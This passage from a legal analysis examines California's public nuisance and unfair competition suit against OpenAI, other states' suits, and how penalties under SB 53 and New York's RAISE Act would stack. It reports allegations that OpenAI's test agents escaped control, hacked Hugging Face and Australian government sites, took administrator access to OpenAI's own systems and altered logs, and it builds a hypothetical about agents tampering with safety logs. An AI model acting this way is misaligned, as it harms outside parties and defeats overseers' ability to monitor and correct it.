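The second claim is public nuisance, which in California means a substantial and unreasonable interference that affects a community or a considerable number of people. Courts decide whether an interference is unreasonable partly by weighing the harm against the social value of the conduct. Bonta argues that the potential harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the value of unsafe testing. He also accuses OpenAI of impeding Californians' use of their property by disrupting local organisations and services, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue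 AI behaviour*.

Nuisance will probably be harder to prove than deception, although California courts are willing to apply nuisance law to a hazard that a business helped create. In *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products* (2017), an appeal court upheld a public nuisance judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. But that paint was already on the walls of houses where children lived, while much of the harm Bonta describes has not happened. OpenAI can argue that the risk of a future attack does not yet interfere with anyone's property.

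Bonta tries to answer this by showing that the Hugging Face attack was not an isolated accident. He cites OpenAI's own report of more than 80 losses of control during testing. In his public statement he called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which could suggest that the others were similar. IBTimes UK points out that they are self-reported cases, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

Besides the Hugging Face incident, Bonta's complaint alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, and that agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. The Australian allegation helps him show that agents had reached outsiders' systems before July. The allegation about OpenAI's own systems is better evidence of poor control than of a public nuisance, because the company was the one affected.

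He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money or property it acquired through unfair competition, and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. He also wants civil penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the order would require monitoring systems and secure testing environments. The penalty clauses in SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not authorise a judge to order such measures.

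### Whether Bonta is relying on SB 53

The accounts of the lawsuit by the Associated Press, CBS News, Engadget, IBTimes UK, the Los Angeles Times and Reuters do not mention SB 53. Those that identify the legal claims mention only public nuisance and either the Unfair Competition Law or consumer protection law more generally.

The complaint may still rely on SB 53. The "unlawful" part of California's Unfair Competition Law lets the state rely on a violation of almost any other law, which California courts call "borrowing" that law. Bonta could have cited SB 53 as one of the laws OpenAI violated without making it a separate claim, and a short news report could omit that. The allegation of unauthorised access seems to fit California's computer crime statute better than SB 53, but that is only a guess from the wording.

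If Bonta did leave SB 53 out, his reason isn't in the coverage, so any explanation is an inference. One possible reason is that Cal OES considers the attack to have fallen below the reporting threshold. If Bonta sued OpenAI for not reporting the attack, OpenAI would quote a deputy director of the state's own agency in its defence.

Bonta could avoid that problem by alleging a false statement or a broken promise in OpenAI's framework, since neither violation depends on a reportable incident. But SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers only catastrophic risk and compliance with the framework. An assurance that a sandbox was secure could mislead the public without concerning either subject. Bonta can challenge such an assurance under the Unfair Competition Law.

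SB 53's limited remedies explain why he would want another law, but not why he would leave SB 53 out, since he could use both and still ask for an injunction. He may have wanted to avoid a dispute over undefined terms in the first major case about rogue agents. The California Assembly analysis describes SB 53 as taking "a very light-touch approach that focuses on transparency", and OpenAI could cite that description to argue that lawmakers never meant the statute to govern how laboratories secure their tests.

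Bonta may also be waiting for evidence. If OpenAI should have reported the attack by 4 August 2026, California's one-year limit on suing for penalties would give him until early August 2027 to add that claim. By then, he might find out from the company's internal records when its staff learned that the agents had altered their logs.

### OpenAI's complaint that California singled it out

In statements to the Associated Press and CBS News, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri objected that California seemed to be targeting one company for a problem that all major AI laboratories have found. He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals.

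In their September letter to Congress, Bonta and the other attorneys general wrote that Anthropic and Meta had acknowledged similar behaviour by their agents, according to ABC Color's *Veinticinco estados de EE.UU. instan al Congreso a regular la IA* (2026). This partly supports OpenAI, which can use it to argue that the problem calls for industry-wide rules.

It's a weak defence in court, though. A company can't usually defeat a consumer protection case by showing that its competitors did the same thing, and the state can sue one company before the others. The argument could also hurt OpenAI on the deception claim. If every major laboratory knew that agents could escape or hide their actions, OpenAI would have had less reason to assure the public that its controls were strict.

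### Lawsuits over ChatGPT by other states

Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI on 1 June, when it filed a case in a state court in Highlands County against five OpenAI companies and the chief executive, Sam Altman. PPC Land (2026) lists ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. The state is seeking an injunction, damages, civil penalties and any improper profits. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI and Altman put speed to market ahead of users' safety and exposed children to serious risk.

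In April, the attorney general's office had opened a criminal investigation into ChatGPT's alleged role in a shooting that killed two people at Florida State University. OpenAI has denied that its products are connected to the allegations, according to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*.

On 14 October, eight more states sued OpenAI, each in its own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They claim that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and has coached users, including teenagers, to hurt themselves or others. Like Bonta, they rely on consumer protection law and public nuisance. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports that they also accuse OpenAI of collecting minors' personal information without adequate safeguards.

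These are mainly consumer-harm cases, but the states' demands also cover frontier safety. The states want courts to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure the models are aligned with human values, according to Reuters' *Eight US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026). They also cite AI cybersecurity incidents as evidence of poor risk management, Mint reports.

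A judge might well hesitate to grant that order. A court normally tailors an injunction to the violation the plaintiff has proved, and evidence that ChatGPT gave a teenager dangerous advice does not obviously justify restricting research on self-improving models. An order about age checks or advertising would be easier to defend. The request goes much further than anything in SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

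Reuters calls these cases the most significant coordinated state action against an AI company. The eight states filed on the same day and sought similar orders while keeping their cases separate. California and New York could do the same under their AI laws.

### Two letters after the Hugging Face attack

After the attack, fifteen states wrote to OpenAI. They told the company to preserve its records, protect employees who report harmful conduct from retaliation, and stop the tests that led to the breach until it could show it could run them safely. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026) also reports that the states believe OpenAI may have violated state and federal laws, including consumer protection and data privacy statutes. The letter can't force OpenAI to stop testing, but the company would find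 it hard to explain any later loss of records.

On 24 September, a different group of 26 attorneys general wrote to the leaders of Congress. James led the effort and Bonta signed, along with the attorneys general of 22 other states, the District of Columbia and American Samoa. ABC News' headline, *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026), gives a lower number of states, but the list of signers in Formosa Deportiva's article of the same title, which appears to be a reprint, includes 24 states.

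Oklahoma was the only state to sign both letters. Together, the two groups included 38 states, which is broad support for action on frontier safety. The fifteen made demands of OpenAI directly, while the larger group asked Congress to make rules for the industry. Only one of the eight states that sued in October, Arizona, had signed the letter to Congress. Kansas's attorney general, Kris Kobach, said of federal legislation, "We are not going to hold our breath."

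The 26 attorneys general asked for federal supervision of safety tests by specialists using uniform performance measures. They also wanted a coordinated government response to incidents, with public findings so that other companies could fix the same faults, according to Infobae. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026) adds the conditions that Congress must not override state AI regulation and that state attorneys general must have full authority to enforce the federal rules.

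A joint case would be much easier if Congress let states enforce a federal AI safety law in federal court. California and New York could then sue a developer together, as they did with Meta, and add claims under their own laws for the same judge to hear. Until then, the signers wrote, they were "working to hold frontier AI labs accountable under existing state laws".

### How far the two offices coordinated

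The letter to Congress is the clearest evidence that James and Bonta agree on policy. It gives little evidence about whether they coordinate enforcement, because an attorney general can sign a letter without sharing documents or giving up any freedom to act.

The attorneys general of California and New York may have deliberately divided the work between their investigations. New York was already examining ChatGPT's effects on users in June, so California could concentrate on the July attack without asking OpenAI for the same records. OpenAI is also based in San Francisco, and Bonta already had an agreement with it. But the investigations would look the same if each office had followed its own priorities. The offices may also have shared evidence privately, since attorneys general rarely publish their evidence-sharing agreements.

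Reuters reports that Bonta's lawsuit was the first by a state over the attacks, and that several attorneys general, whom it does not name, have said they are investigating breaches involving OpenAI's models. On 17 November, the day after Bonta sued, James announced the frontier safety unit that will enforce New York's RAISE Act. The act will not apply to anything OpenAI did in July.

If California settled with OpenAI, New York could still sue over the same assurances about testing, so OpenAI would have a reason to include James in any negotiations even though she has not sued. Her office could influence a frontier-safety settlement before bringing any case under the RAISE Act.

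### Why general consumer law may matter more than either AI law

New York can realistically respond to the July attack only under its general laws. Section 63(12) of the Executive Law, which James usually uses to issue subpoenas, also lets her ask a court to stop repeated fraud or illegality and to award restitution and damages. Section 349 of the General Business Law has long prohibited deceptive practices, and a recent amendment extended it to unfair and abusive ones. She could use either law to challenge OpenAI's assurances about testing if those assurances reached consumers in New York.

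General consumer law will still be useful after 1 January 2027. An attorney general who alleges deception compares what the company told the public with what it did, and doesn't have to prove that a model "lost control" or that catastrophic risk "materially increased".

OpenAI might argue that California's legislature has dealt with frontier safety in SB 53, so a court should not use the older and broader Unfair Competition Law to demand more. In *Cel-Tech Communications v. Los Angeles Cellular Telephone* (1999), the California Supreme Court held that plaintiffs can't use that law against conduct the legislature has expressly permitted. But the court also held that a legislature does not permit something merely by failing to prohibit it. Bonta therefore has the stronger argument, because SB 53 requires disclosure without permitting careless testing, and its duties add to those under other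 laws.

Consumer law is less useful against a developer that never described its testing, because an attorney general has few statements to challenge, however badly the developer ran the tests. SB 53 and the RAISE Act help by making large developers publish their frameworks and describe their safeguards. If a developer promises in its framework that staff will monitor agents during dangerous tests and nobody does, a state can treat the promise as a deceptive statement and the failure to keep it as a violation of its AI law.

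Each state's attorney general might also be able to use the state's general laws to get an injunction based on the AI law itself. California could treat a violation of SB 53 as an "unlawful" practice, and New York could treat repeated violations of the RAISE Act as "illegality" under section 63(12). A developer would object that lawmakers chose financial penalties for these violations and could have added injunctions. The attorneys general would reply that both acts preserve existing remedies. If courts agreed, a developer that kept missing New York's 72-hour deadline could be fined and ordered to change how it detects and reports incidents.

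## Two penalties for the same conduct

From January 2027, a developer that skips a safety test promised in its frontier AI framework could owe penalties to both California and New York for the same omission. Neither act reduces the penalty by what the developer has already paid the other state. Section 5(c) of SB 53, as copied in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and section 1424 of New York's act also preserve duties under other law. A developer would therefore struggle to argue that either legislature meant one state's penalty to replace the other's.

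### What the caps add up to

Suppose a developer commits n violations and each one breaks both laws. California can seek up to $1 million for each violation, or n million dollars in total. New York can seek up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for each later one, or (3n − 2) million dollars in total. The combined maximum is (4n − 2) million dollars, which is $2 million for the first violation and $4 million for each one after it.

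A developer might fail to report a critical safety incident, mislead the public about catastrophic risk, and release three models without the outside testing it promised in its framework. If each release is a separate violation, there are five violations, and the developer could owe up to $5 million to California and $13 million to New York, or $18 million in total. If the three releases count as one violation, there are three violations, and the maximum total falls to $10 million.

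The formula works only if the developer broke both laws each time. If it reported the incident on the tenth day, it missed New York's 72-hour deadline but met California's 15-day one, so the maximum penalty for the five violations would be $17 million. Anything the developer did before 1 January 2027 can be penalized only in California.

These sums are maximums, and the judge sets the actual penalty according to severity. Both legislatures cut the maximums by 90 percent before settling on the current text. New York's were originally $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster, and California's was cut from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly analysis. Under the earlier maximums, the five violations could have cost $180 million.

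### How a court might count violations

Neither act defines "violation", but three of the four grounds for a penalty suggest a natural unit to count: the document, the statement and the incident. The fourth ground, which Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* applies to a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", has no such unit.

In the example, the developer would argue that it made one decision, to stop using outside testers, and that the three releases followed from it. An attorney general would answer that the framework promised a test before every release, so the developer broke its promise three times. The attorney general's argument seems better when a promise applies to each model. It works less well for a continuing duty, such as maintaining a safety committee, because a company could neglect the committee for a year without committing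 separate acts that a court could easily count.

An attorney general might also try to count each day of delay separately, so that a report filed 30 days late became 30 violations. The wording of New York's law weighs against this, because the legislature set a penalty "for each day" in section 1428(5), on registration, but left those words out of section 1427. SB 53 has no daily penalty that would support the same argument, but reporting one incident a month late is still a single failure to report on time.

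Repetition is harder to deal with. If a developer puts the same misleading sentence in its framework and three system cards, a state could plausibly count it as four statements.

### "First" and "subsequent" violations in New York

"Subsequent" ordinarily means later in time. On that reading, New York's attorney general could bring all five violations in one lawsuit and seek up to $3 million for each one after the first. A developer would argue that the higher cap is for companies that commit another violation after losing in court, so every violation in the state's first lawsuit is a "first" one. It might also propose, as a compromise, that the lower cap apply to the first violation of each kind. The table shows the combined maximum for both states under each reading.

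| Which violations have New York's $1 million cap | If the releases are three violations | If the releases are one violation |
|---|---|---|
| Only the earliest | $18 million | $10 million |
| The earliest of each kind | $14 million | $6 million |
| All those committed before a court ruling | $10 million | $6 million |

The attorney general probably has the stronger argument. New York's sentencing law for repeat felons expressly requires that a court imposed the earlier sentence before the defendant committed the new crime, and section 1427 has no comparable condition. In *Deal v. United States* (1993), the US Supreme Court read a federal gun statute in a similar way. A jury had convicted a man of six bank robberies in one trial, and the Court treated his second through sixth gun convictions as "second or subsequent" ones, which carried much longer sentences. Congress later changed that statute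 because the results were harsh. A New York judge who disliked the same result here could award less than the cap.

The compromise has the least support in the text. Section 1427 lists all four kinds of failure in the same sentence and refers to "a first violation", not to the first of each kind.

A California judgment probably wouldn't make the next New York violation "subsequent". In the text on the New York State Senate site, section 1427 refers to documents required "under this article" and to statements and reports covered by the act's own sections, so only violations of New York law count. This is slightly less clear for breaches of the developer's framework, because the developer publishes one framework for both states and the clause doesn't specify which state's law the earlier breach must have violated. Still, it would be odd to treat a company as having violated New York's act by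 breaking its framework in 2026, before the act applied.

The judgment could help New York indirectly. If a California court found that a developer broke its own framework in February 2027, and the developer did so again in June, New York's attorney general could sue over both breaches and use the finding to help prove the earlier one. She could then ask for up to $3 million for the June breach. She would have no finding to use if the developer had settled with California without admitting anything.

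### Penalties outside the two caps

New York's DFS office can add its penalty of $1,000 a day for registration failures, but not if the developer's only failure was paying its share of the office's costs late. The attorney general might also be able to seek a much larger sum for the same registration failure, because a disclosure statement is arguably a document the act requires a developer to "transmit". Section 1428(5) applies "in addition to any other penalty or liability" under the act. If the developer in the example also registered 30 days late, it could owe the DFS office $30,000 and, on this argument, the attorney general up to another $3 million.

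California's Unfair Competition Law allows only $2,500 per violation, but it could produce the largest penalties. Four hundred violations would equal SB 53's maximum penalty for a single violation. More than 2,000 would exceed the $5 million California penalty in the example, and more than 7,200 would exceed the $18 million combined penalty for both states. IBTimes UK reports that in the OpenAI lawsuit, the state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If both named companies were liable for every violation, half as many violations would produce the same totals.

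The size of the penalty again depends on how the court counts violations. If it treated each of the 80 losses of control that OpenAI reportedly disclosed as one violation by each defendant, the penalty would be only $400,000. The state could reach a far higher total by counting misleading communications instead. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties under this law and the state's false advertising law over the marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had set the penalty at $1,250 for each deceptive communication, and the appeal court upheld it for more than 240,000 of them.

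An AI developer's safety claims on its website could also reach a large audience. If 10,000 Californians read one misleading page and a court counted each reader as a $2,500 violation, the penalty would be $25 million. California courts have no single method of counting violations and choose one that suits the facts, so a judge might instead treat the page as one violation. Section 350-d of New York's General Business Law similarly allows penalties of up to $5,000 for each deceptive practice or false advertisement.

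### The sums beside a developer's revenue

A penalty of $18 million would be 3.6 percent of a year's revenue for a company that barely qualifies as a large frontier developer, with revenue of $500 million, which is enough to affect its plans. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the same penalty would be 0.09 percent, or about eight hours of sales. That company would have to violate both states' laws 51 times before the combined maximum penalties exceeded one percent of its revenue.

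Google, which develops frontier models, had nearly $150 billion in advertising revenue in 2020, according to the Washington State Attorney General's *AG more than doubles Washington recovery by rejecting multistate settlement*. That was roughly $18 million an hour. A company of that size would worry more about a court order, a damaging finding or a delayed release than about paying the statutory maximum twice.

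### Whether the Constitution forbids paying twice

The Fifth Amendment's double jeopardy rule, which forbids punishing a person twice for the same offence, won't protect a developer from penalties in both states. In *Gamble v. United States* (2019), Alabama and then the federal government prosecuted a man for possessing the same handgun. The Supreme Court allowed both prosecutions because an offence is a breach of a particular government's law, so one act that breaks two governments' laws can be two offences. *Heath v. Alabama* (1985) had already applied this reasoning to two states, after Georgia and Alabama both convicted the same man of murdering his wife.

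The rule against double jeopardy would not protect the developer even if California and New York were a single government. In *Hudson v. United States* (1997), three bankers paid penalties to a federal regulator, and federal prosecutors then charged them over the same loans. The Supreme Court held that double jeopardy bars only a second criminal punishment, and that a court needs "the clearest proof" to treat a penalty as criminal when the legislature called it civil. The California and New York legislatures called the penalties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act civil.

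Both states restrict criminal prosecution for an act that has already led to a conviction or acquittal elsewhere, although the federal Constitution doesn't require them to. Neither legislature extended that protection to civil penalties.

The Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines is more promising, because it can apply to civil penalties that are partly meant to punish. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), Hosep Bajakajian had tried to leave the country with $357,144 in cash without reporting it, and the government sought to take all of it. The Supreme Court held that this would be grossly disproportionate, because the money was lawful and his only crime was failing to report it. A developer that missed a reporting deadline after an incident in which nobody was hurt would cite the case.

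*Timbs v. Indiana* (2019) made the ban binding on the states. The California Supreme Court explained how to apply it in *People ex rel. Lockyer v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co.* (2005). The company had given away cigarettes at public events, and a trial court had imposed a penalty of about $14.8 million. The California Supreme Court sent the penalty back for reconsideration and told the trial court to weigh the company's culpability, the relationship between the harm and the penalty, the penalties in similar statutes, and the company's ability to pay. New York's Court of Appeals used a similar approach in *County of Nassau v. Canavan* (2003), a case about the forfeiture of a car.

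Two of California's excessive-fines factors would count against a large AI developer. It can afford $1 million per violation, and the most similar statute, New York's, has a higher cap. In the Johnson & Johnson case, the appeal court rejected an excessive fines argument against a penalty many times larger than any in the examples here. A developer could ask the second state's judge to consider what it had already paid the first, but the judge would be reviewing only the second state's fine, and no settled rule requires judges to add the two together.

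A developer could also argue that one state is punishing conduct that occurred in the other. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), an Alabama jury awarded $4 million in punitive damages because BMW had sold a repainted car as new. The jury apparently took into account sales in states where BMW's policy was lawful. Alabama's high court reduced the award to $2 million, and the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the reduced award, holding that a state can't punish a company for conduct that was lawful where it occurred. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Court added that a state generally has no legitimate interest in imposing punitive damages for acts outside its borders, even unlawful ones.

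The *BMW* rule barely applies because California and New York prohibit almost the same things, but *State Farm* is more relevant. If engineers in San Francisco skipped a test, the developer could argue that only California may penalise the omission. New York would reply that the developer then offered the untested model to New Yorkers. For a missed report, the developer has almost no territorial argument, because it owed a separate report to an office in New York. Both *BMW* and *State Farm* also concern punitive damages, which juries award without a fixed limit, whereas the AI laws set maximum penalties in advance.

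The excessive fines argument is therefore the strongest. It applies to civil penalties, it does not depend on treating the two states as one government, and a judge who accepts it can reduce the penalty without dismissing the case. It would still probably fail against penalties within the AI laws' caps. It would be most likely to succeed against an Unfair Competition Law penalty based on thousands of counts from one statement that harmed nobody.

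A developer may do better to ask the second judge for a lower penalty under the statute than to make a constitutional argument. Both laws set maximum penalties but no minimums. The attorney general could object that paying a penalty to another state does not make the violation less severe, but a judge who thought the first penalty was sufficient could justify a small second one.

### How California settled separately with Google and Blackbaud

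California has twice settled separately after a large coalition that included New York had settled over the same conduct. In November 2022, Google agreed to pay $391.5 million to 40 states, which alleged that it had misled users about its "Web & App Activity" setting, which recorded their location even when they had turned "Location History" off. New York's share was more than $20 million, according to Long Island Business' *Attorney General James and Multistate Coalition Secure $391.5 Million from Google*. The Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Announces Historic Google Settlement Over Location Tracking Practices* (2022) lists New York among the states but not California.

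California had run its own investigation for several years and reached similar findings. Google agreed in September 2023 to pay the state $93 million (Brasseur, 2023). None of these accounts mentions a credit for the $391.5 million. California has about twice as many people as New York but received more than four times as much.

Washington, which had investigated Google with the other states, also did well by suing separately in January 2022. It obtained $39.9 million, which the Washington State Attorney General estimates was more than double the state's share of the joint settlement. The office has an interest in making its result look good, but Washington did receive about $5 per resident, compared with about $2.40 in California and $1 in New York. Another five attorneys general settled together for $9 million, according to the New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Attorney General Formella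 Announces Multistate Settlement with Google Over Deceptive Location Tracking*. Google paid a total of $533.4 million under the four agreements.

The two settlements overlapped more in what Google promised to do than in what it paid. Both the 40-state settlement and Washington's require Google to show more information when users change a location setting and to maintain a detailed page on location technologies, so it could largely satisfy both with one set of changes.

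The other company, Blackbaud, sells software to charities and schools. In October 2023, it agreed to pay $49.5 million to 49 states and the District of Columbia over a 2020 ransomware attack that exposed millions of people's personal information (Connecticut Attorney General, *Attorney General Tong Announces $49.5 Million Multistate Settlement with Blackbaud*, 2023). New York received $2.9 million (NonProfit PRO, *Blackbaud Reaches $50M Settlement With 49 States, District of Columbia*). California, the only state that didn't join, settled for $6.75 million in June 2024. That was only slightly more per resident than New York received, so a state doesn't always gain much by holding out.

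The 2023 agreement contained a "most favored nation" clause. If Blackbaud accepted stricter conduct terms with another state within a year, the company and the original states would discuss the difference. Kelley Drye's *Blackbaud Settles Multistate Investigation Related to Data Breach for $49.5 Million* infers that the clause was aimed at California. The clause protected the 49 states from getting weaker terms than California did, but it covered only conduct terms and gave Blackbaud no credit for money already paid.

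The AI laws could lead to more duplication than the Google and Blackbaud cases did. Those companies paid each state for what happened to its own residents, so the payments didn't cover the same people twice. If a developer skips a test and nobody is hurt, there are no victims to divide between California and New York, so each state would penalise the whole omission.

### Credits, releases and joint settlements

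A release is the clause in a settlement where a state gives up listed claims, and it binds only the states that sign. California had not signed Google's 2022 agreement, so it could still demand another $93 million from the company. Likewise, a developer that settles with New York over a skipped test is not protected against California's claims unless California signs too.

Which claims the release covers matters as much as who signs it. If New York's attorney general gave up only claims under the RAISE Act, she could still sue over the same statements under the state's general consumer law. A developer would also want the head of the Department of Financial Services to sign, because an office in that department can impose the daily registration penalty without the attorney general. In California, district attorneys and some city attorneys can also seek penalties under the Unfair Competition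 Law.

A credit reduces what a developer owes one state by what it has paid another. Suppose the developer pays California $2 million for the three untested releases and then agrees with New York on a $7 million penalty for the same releases. With a full credit, it would pay New York $5 million. New York's attorney general would be giving up $2 million because California had collected first, so she would want something in return, such as an independent auditor or a quicker settlement. Routine credits would also encourage each state to settle first.

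A joint settlement avoids that race. The two attorneys general could each keep a penalty for the report their own state never received and agree on one sum for the three untested releases. Together, the states could seek $12 million for those releases if New York's higher cap applied to all three. If they settled for $6 million and divided it equally, the developer would pay half that amount. The developer could insist that the payment and the release of claims take effect only after a judge in each state had approved the settlement.

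A developer would normally settle without admitting that it broke the law, and it could later claim that its next violation in New York was its "first". New York's attorney general could prevent that argument by including a clause in the settlement stating that the settled conduct counts as a first violation under section 1427.

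## Parallel lawsuits and challenges to the laws

A developer that refuses to settle could face two trials over one incident. Suppose that in March 2027 a developer's AI agents alter the logs its safety staff rely on. The staff find out on 1 April, but the developer tells neither state until 30 April, after both reporting deadlines. The attorneys general of California and New York each sue for penalties, and the developer replies that both laws are unconstitutional.

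### Why each case would start in its own state's court

Each attorney general would sue under their own state's law, and federal courts generally cannot hear such a case. New York's courts can hear a claim against a company based in San Francisco because the claim concerns a model the company sells in New York and a report it had to file with a New York state office.

The developer might prefer a federal judge. It can transfer ("remove") the case to federal court within 30 days after receiving the complaint, but usually only if the plaintiff could have filed it there. The Supreme Court held in *Louisville & Nashville Railroad v. Mottley* (1908) that a defence based on federal law isn't enough to bring a case into federal court. A developer that thinks SB 53 violates the First Amendment would therefore normally have to argue that in California state court.

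A developer can remove the case to federal court if the attorney general adds a federal claim, as the states did against Meta. But if the attorney general later drops that claim, the case returns to state court under *Royal Canin v. Wullschleger* (2025). A developer might also remove a case if the incident happened while it was working under a federal agency's direction, for example on a military contract. Merely following detailed federal rules is not enough, the Supreme Court held in *Watson v. Philip Morris* (2007).

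The states themselves could also create a route to federal court. If the DFS office or Cal OES designated a federal standard for incident reports, a developer's liability under state law might depend on what that standard meant. Under *Grable & Sons v. Darue* (2005), a federal court can hear a state claim that depends on a disputed and substantial question of federal law. This route is uncertain, though, because a voluntary guidance document might not count as federal law.

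California's existing suit against OpenAI will probably stay where it is, because the reported claims all rest on California law.

Federal courts have a panel that can send similar cases from different districts to one judge for the stages before trial. It has no power over cases in state courts, and no equivalent body exists for the courts of different states. The California and New York judges could still cooperate informally, for instance by letting the parties question a witness once for both cases. A New York judge can dismiss a case if the same parties are already litigating the same claim elsewhere, but that wouldn't help the developer because New York is not a party to California's case.

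### What a finding in one state does in the other

A judgment for California could settle some of the facts in New York's case, though it would not decide New York's claim. Under a rule called issue preclusion, a party that has fully litigated a question and lost usually can't dispute it again. Both states let a new plaintiff use this rule, and the federal Constitution requires each state's courts to respect the other's judgments.

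The rule favours the states. If a California court ruled against the developer on when its staff found the altered logs, New York could use that finding. If the court ruled for the developer, New York could still try to prove a different date, because it had no chance to argue the point in California.

| Finding by a California court | Would it bind the developer in New York? |
|---|---|
| Staff found the altered logs on 1 April | Probably |
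| The developer skipped a test promised in its framework | Probably, because it has one framework for both states |
| Altering logs is a "deceptive technique" under SB 53 | Probably not, because New York's statute is a separate law |
| The violation deserves a $1 million penalty | No |

A California judgment generally can't settle an issue in another case until the appeals are over, but a New York judgment can do so even during an appeal. If New York won first, California might be able to use the finding immediately, while New York could have to wait years to use a finding from California. That delay gives a developer that loses in California a reason to appeal.

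New York might also have trouble collecting its penalty through a California court, because states traditionally have not had to enforce each other's penal judgments. This probably matters little against a company with customers, bank accounts or offices in New York.

### Stricter duties and true conflicts

Two laws conflict when obeying one means breaking the other. The reporting deadlines don't conflict, because a developer that reports to both states within 72 hours meets both. New York's requirement for a framework "in detail" doesn't conflict with California's law either, because a detailed framework can satisfy both.

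Industry groups often use "conflict" more loosely. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a December panel at which Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, gave the example of laws that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information they can collect or keep. These requirements don't truly conflict if a company may check a document and delete it straight away, because it can then obey both, though at some cost.

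Redactions are a more likely source of conflict under the AI laws, although the statutes themselves would not cause it. Both allow but do not require a developer to remove sensitive passages from the documents it publishes. If New York demanded a passage that California had allowed the developer to leave out, the developer could publish it without violating California's law.

Courts in the two states could issue conflicting orders. Suppose a California judge approves a settlement that orders the developer to keep one passage of its framework confidential because the passage describes a flaw in the monitoring system that attackers could exploit. A New York judge then decides that the developer is using security as an excuse and orders it to publish the same passage. The developer can't obey both orders. Showing the passage only to New Yorkers wouldn't keep it confidential, since any of them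 could copy it.

Court orders to correct public statements could also conflict. A California judge might find that engineers could have shut the model down at any time, and forbid the developer to describe the event as a "loss of control" because that would mislead the public. A New York judge might find the opposite and order the developer to issue a notice using those words. The developer could often avoid this conflict by explaining that the two courts had reached different conclusions, unless one of the orders prohibited that explanation.

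Such conflicts are rare but do happen. In *Baker v. General Motors* (1998), a Michigan court had barred a former GM engineer from testifying against the company, but the family of a woman killed in a GM vehicle wanted his testimony in their Missouri lawsuit. The Supreme Court held that Michigan's order could not control what evidence the Missouri court heard. A New York judge might likewise decline to let a California order decide New York's case.

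A developer is unlikely to face incompatible court orders under the AI laws. Both attorneys general would need to obtain orders about conduct, probably under their general laws, since the AI laws' penalty clauses authorise only monetary penalties. Both orders would have to concern the same words, and both judges would have to refuse to change their orders after learning of the conflict. The developer is much more likely to face two different penalties.

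### Suing before a penalty

A developer can challenge either law before facing a penalty. Under *Ex parte Young* (1908), it can ask a federal court to stop a state official from enforcing an unconstitutional statute. The attorney general is the obvious defendant in each state, because no one else can sue for the main penalties.

Under *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), the developer must show that it faces a credible threat of enforcement and that it wants to do something the Constitution arguably protects and the law arguably forbids. A developer that intended to omit a required topic from its framework because it objected to discussing that topic would have a better case than one that merely found a definition confusing.

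A developer that wants a federal judge to hear its challenge should sue early. Once an attorney general has filed an enforcement case in state court, the rule that began with *Younger v. Harris* (1971) generally requires federal judges not to interfere with that case.

The AI company xAI used this approach in Colorado, whose law required developers to guard against discrimination by AI systems. It sued the state's attorney general on 9 April 2026, almost three months before the law was due to take effect, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). The US Justice Department joined the case about two weeks later. On 27 April, a magistrate judge barred Colorado from enforcing the law until the court had ruled on xAI's request for an injunction, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Colorado replaced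 the law with a milder one on 14 May, five weeks after xAI sued, before the court had ruled on whether the original was constitutional.

News searches on 4 December 2026 found no similar challenge to SB 53 or the RAISE Act by a developer or the Justice Department, though the searches could have missed a recent filing. Developers may see little reason to sue over duties that resemble what they already do voluntarily, but that could change after the first large penalty.

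A successful challenge might help only the developer that sued. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges probably can't issue injunctions that protect everyone affected by a policy rather than just the plaintiffs. The case concerned a federal policy, but the Court's reasoning was about judges' powers in general. The developer would also normally need to sue separately in each state, and the federal appeals courts for California and New York could disagree. Disclosure rules could then be unenforceable in one state while almost identical rules remained in force in the other.

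### Interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts have long inferred that states may not interfere too much with that commerce. A developer would probably cite *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989). Connecticut had required brewers to promise that their prices there were no higher than in neighbouring states, which in effect restricted what they could charge elsewhere. The Supreme Court struck down the law and said a state may not directly control commerce entirely outside its borders.

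xAI made a similar argument against Colorado, objecting that the law covered any AI system that affected even one resident. A developer could say the same about New York's act, which applies to a whole model once it is available in New York, even if every engineer and every test is in California.

The states' best answer is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in cramped conditions, and almost all the affected farms were in other states. The pork producers relied on *Healy*, but the Supreme Court said that *Healy* and the other earlier cases were about states favouring their own businesses, and that a state law isn't invalid just because it changes how companies operate elsewhere.

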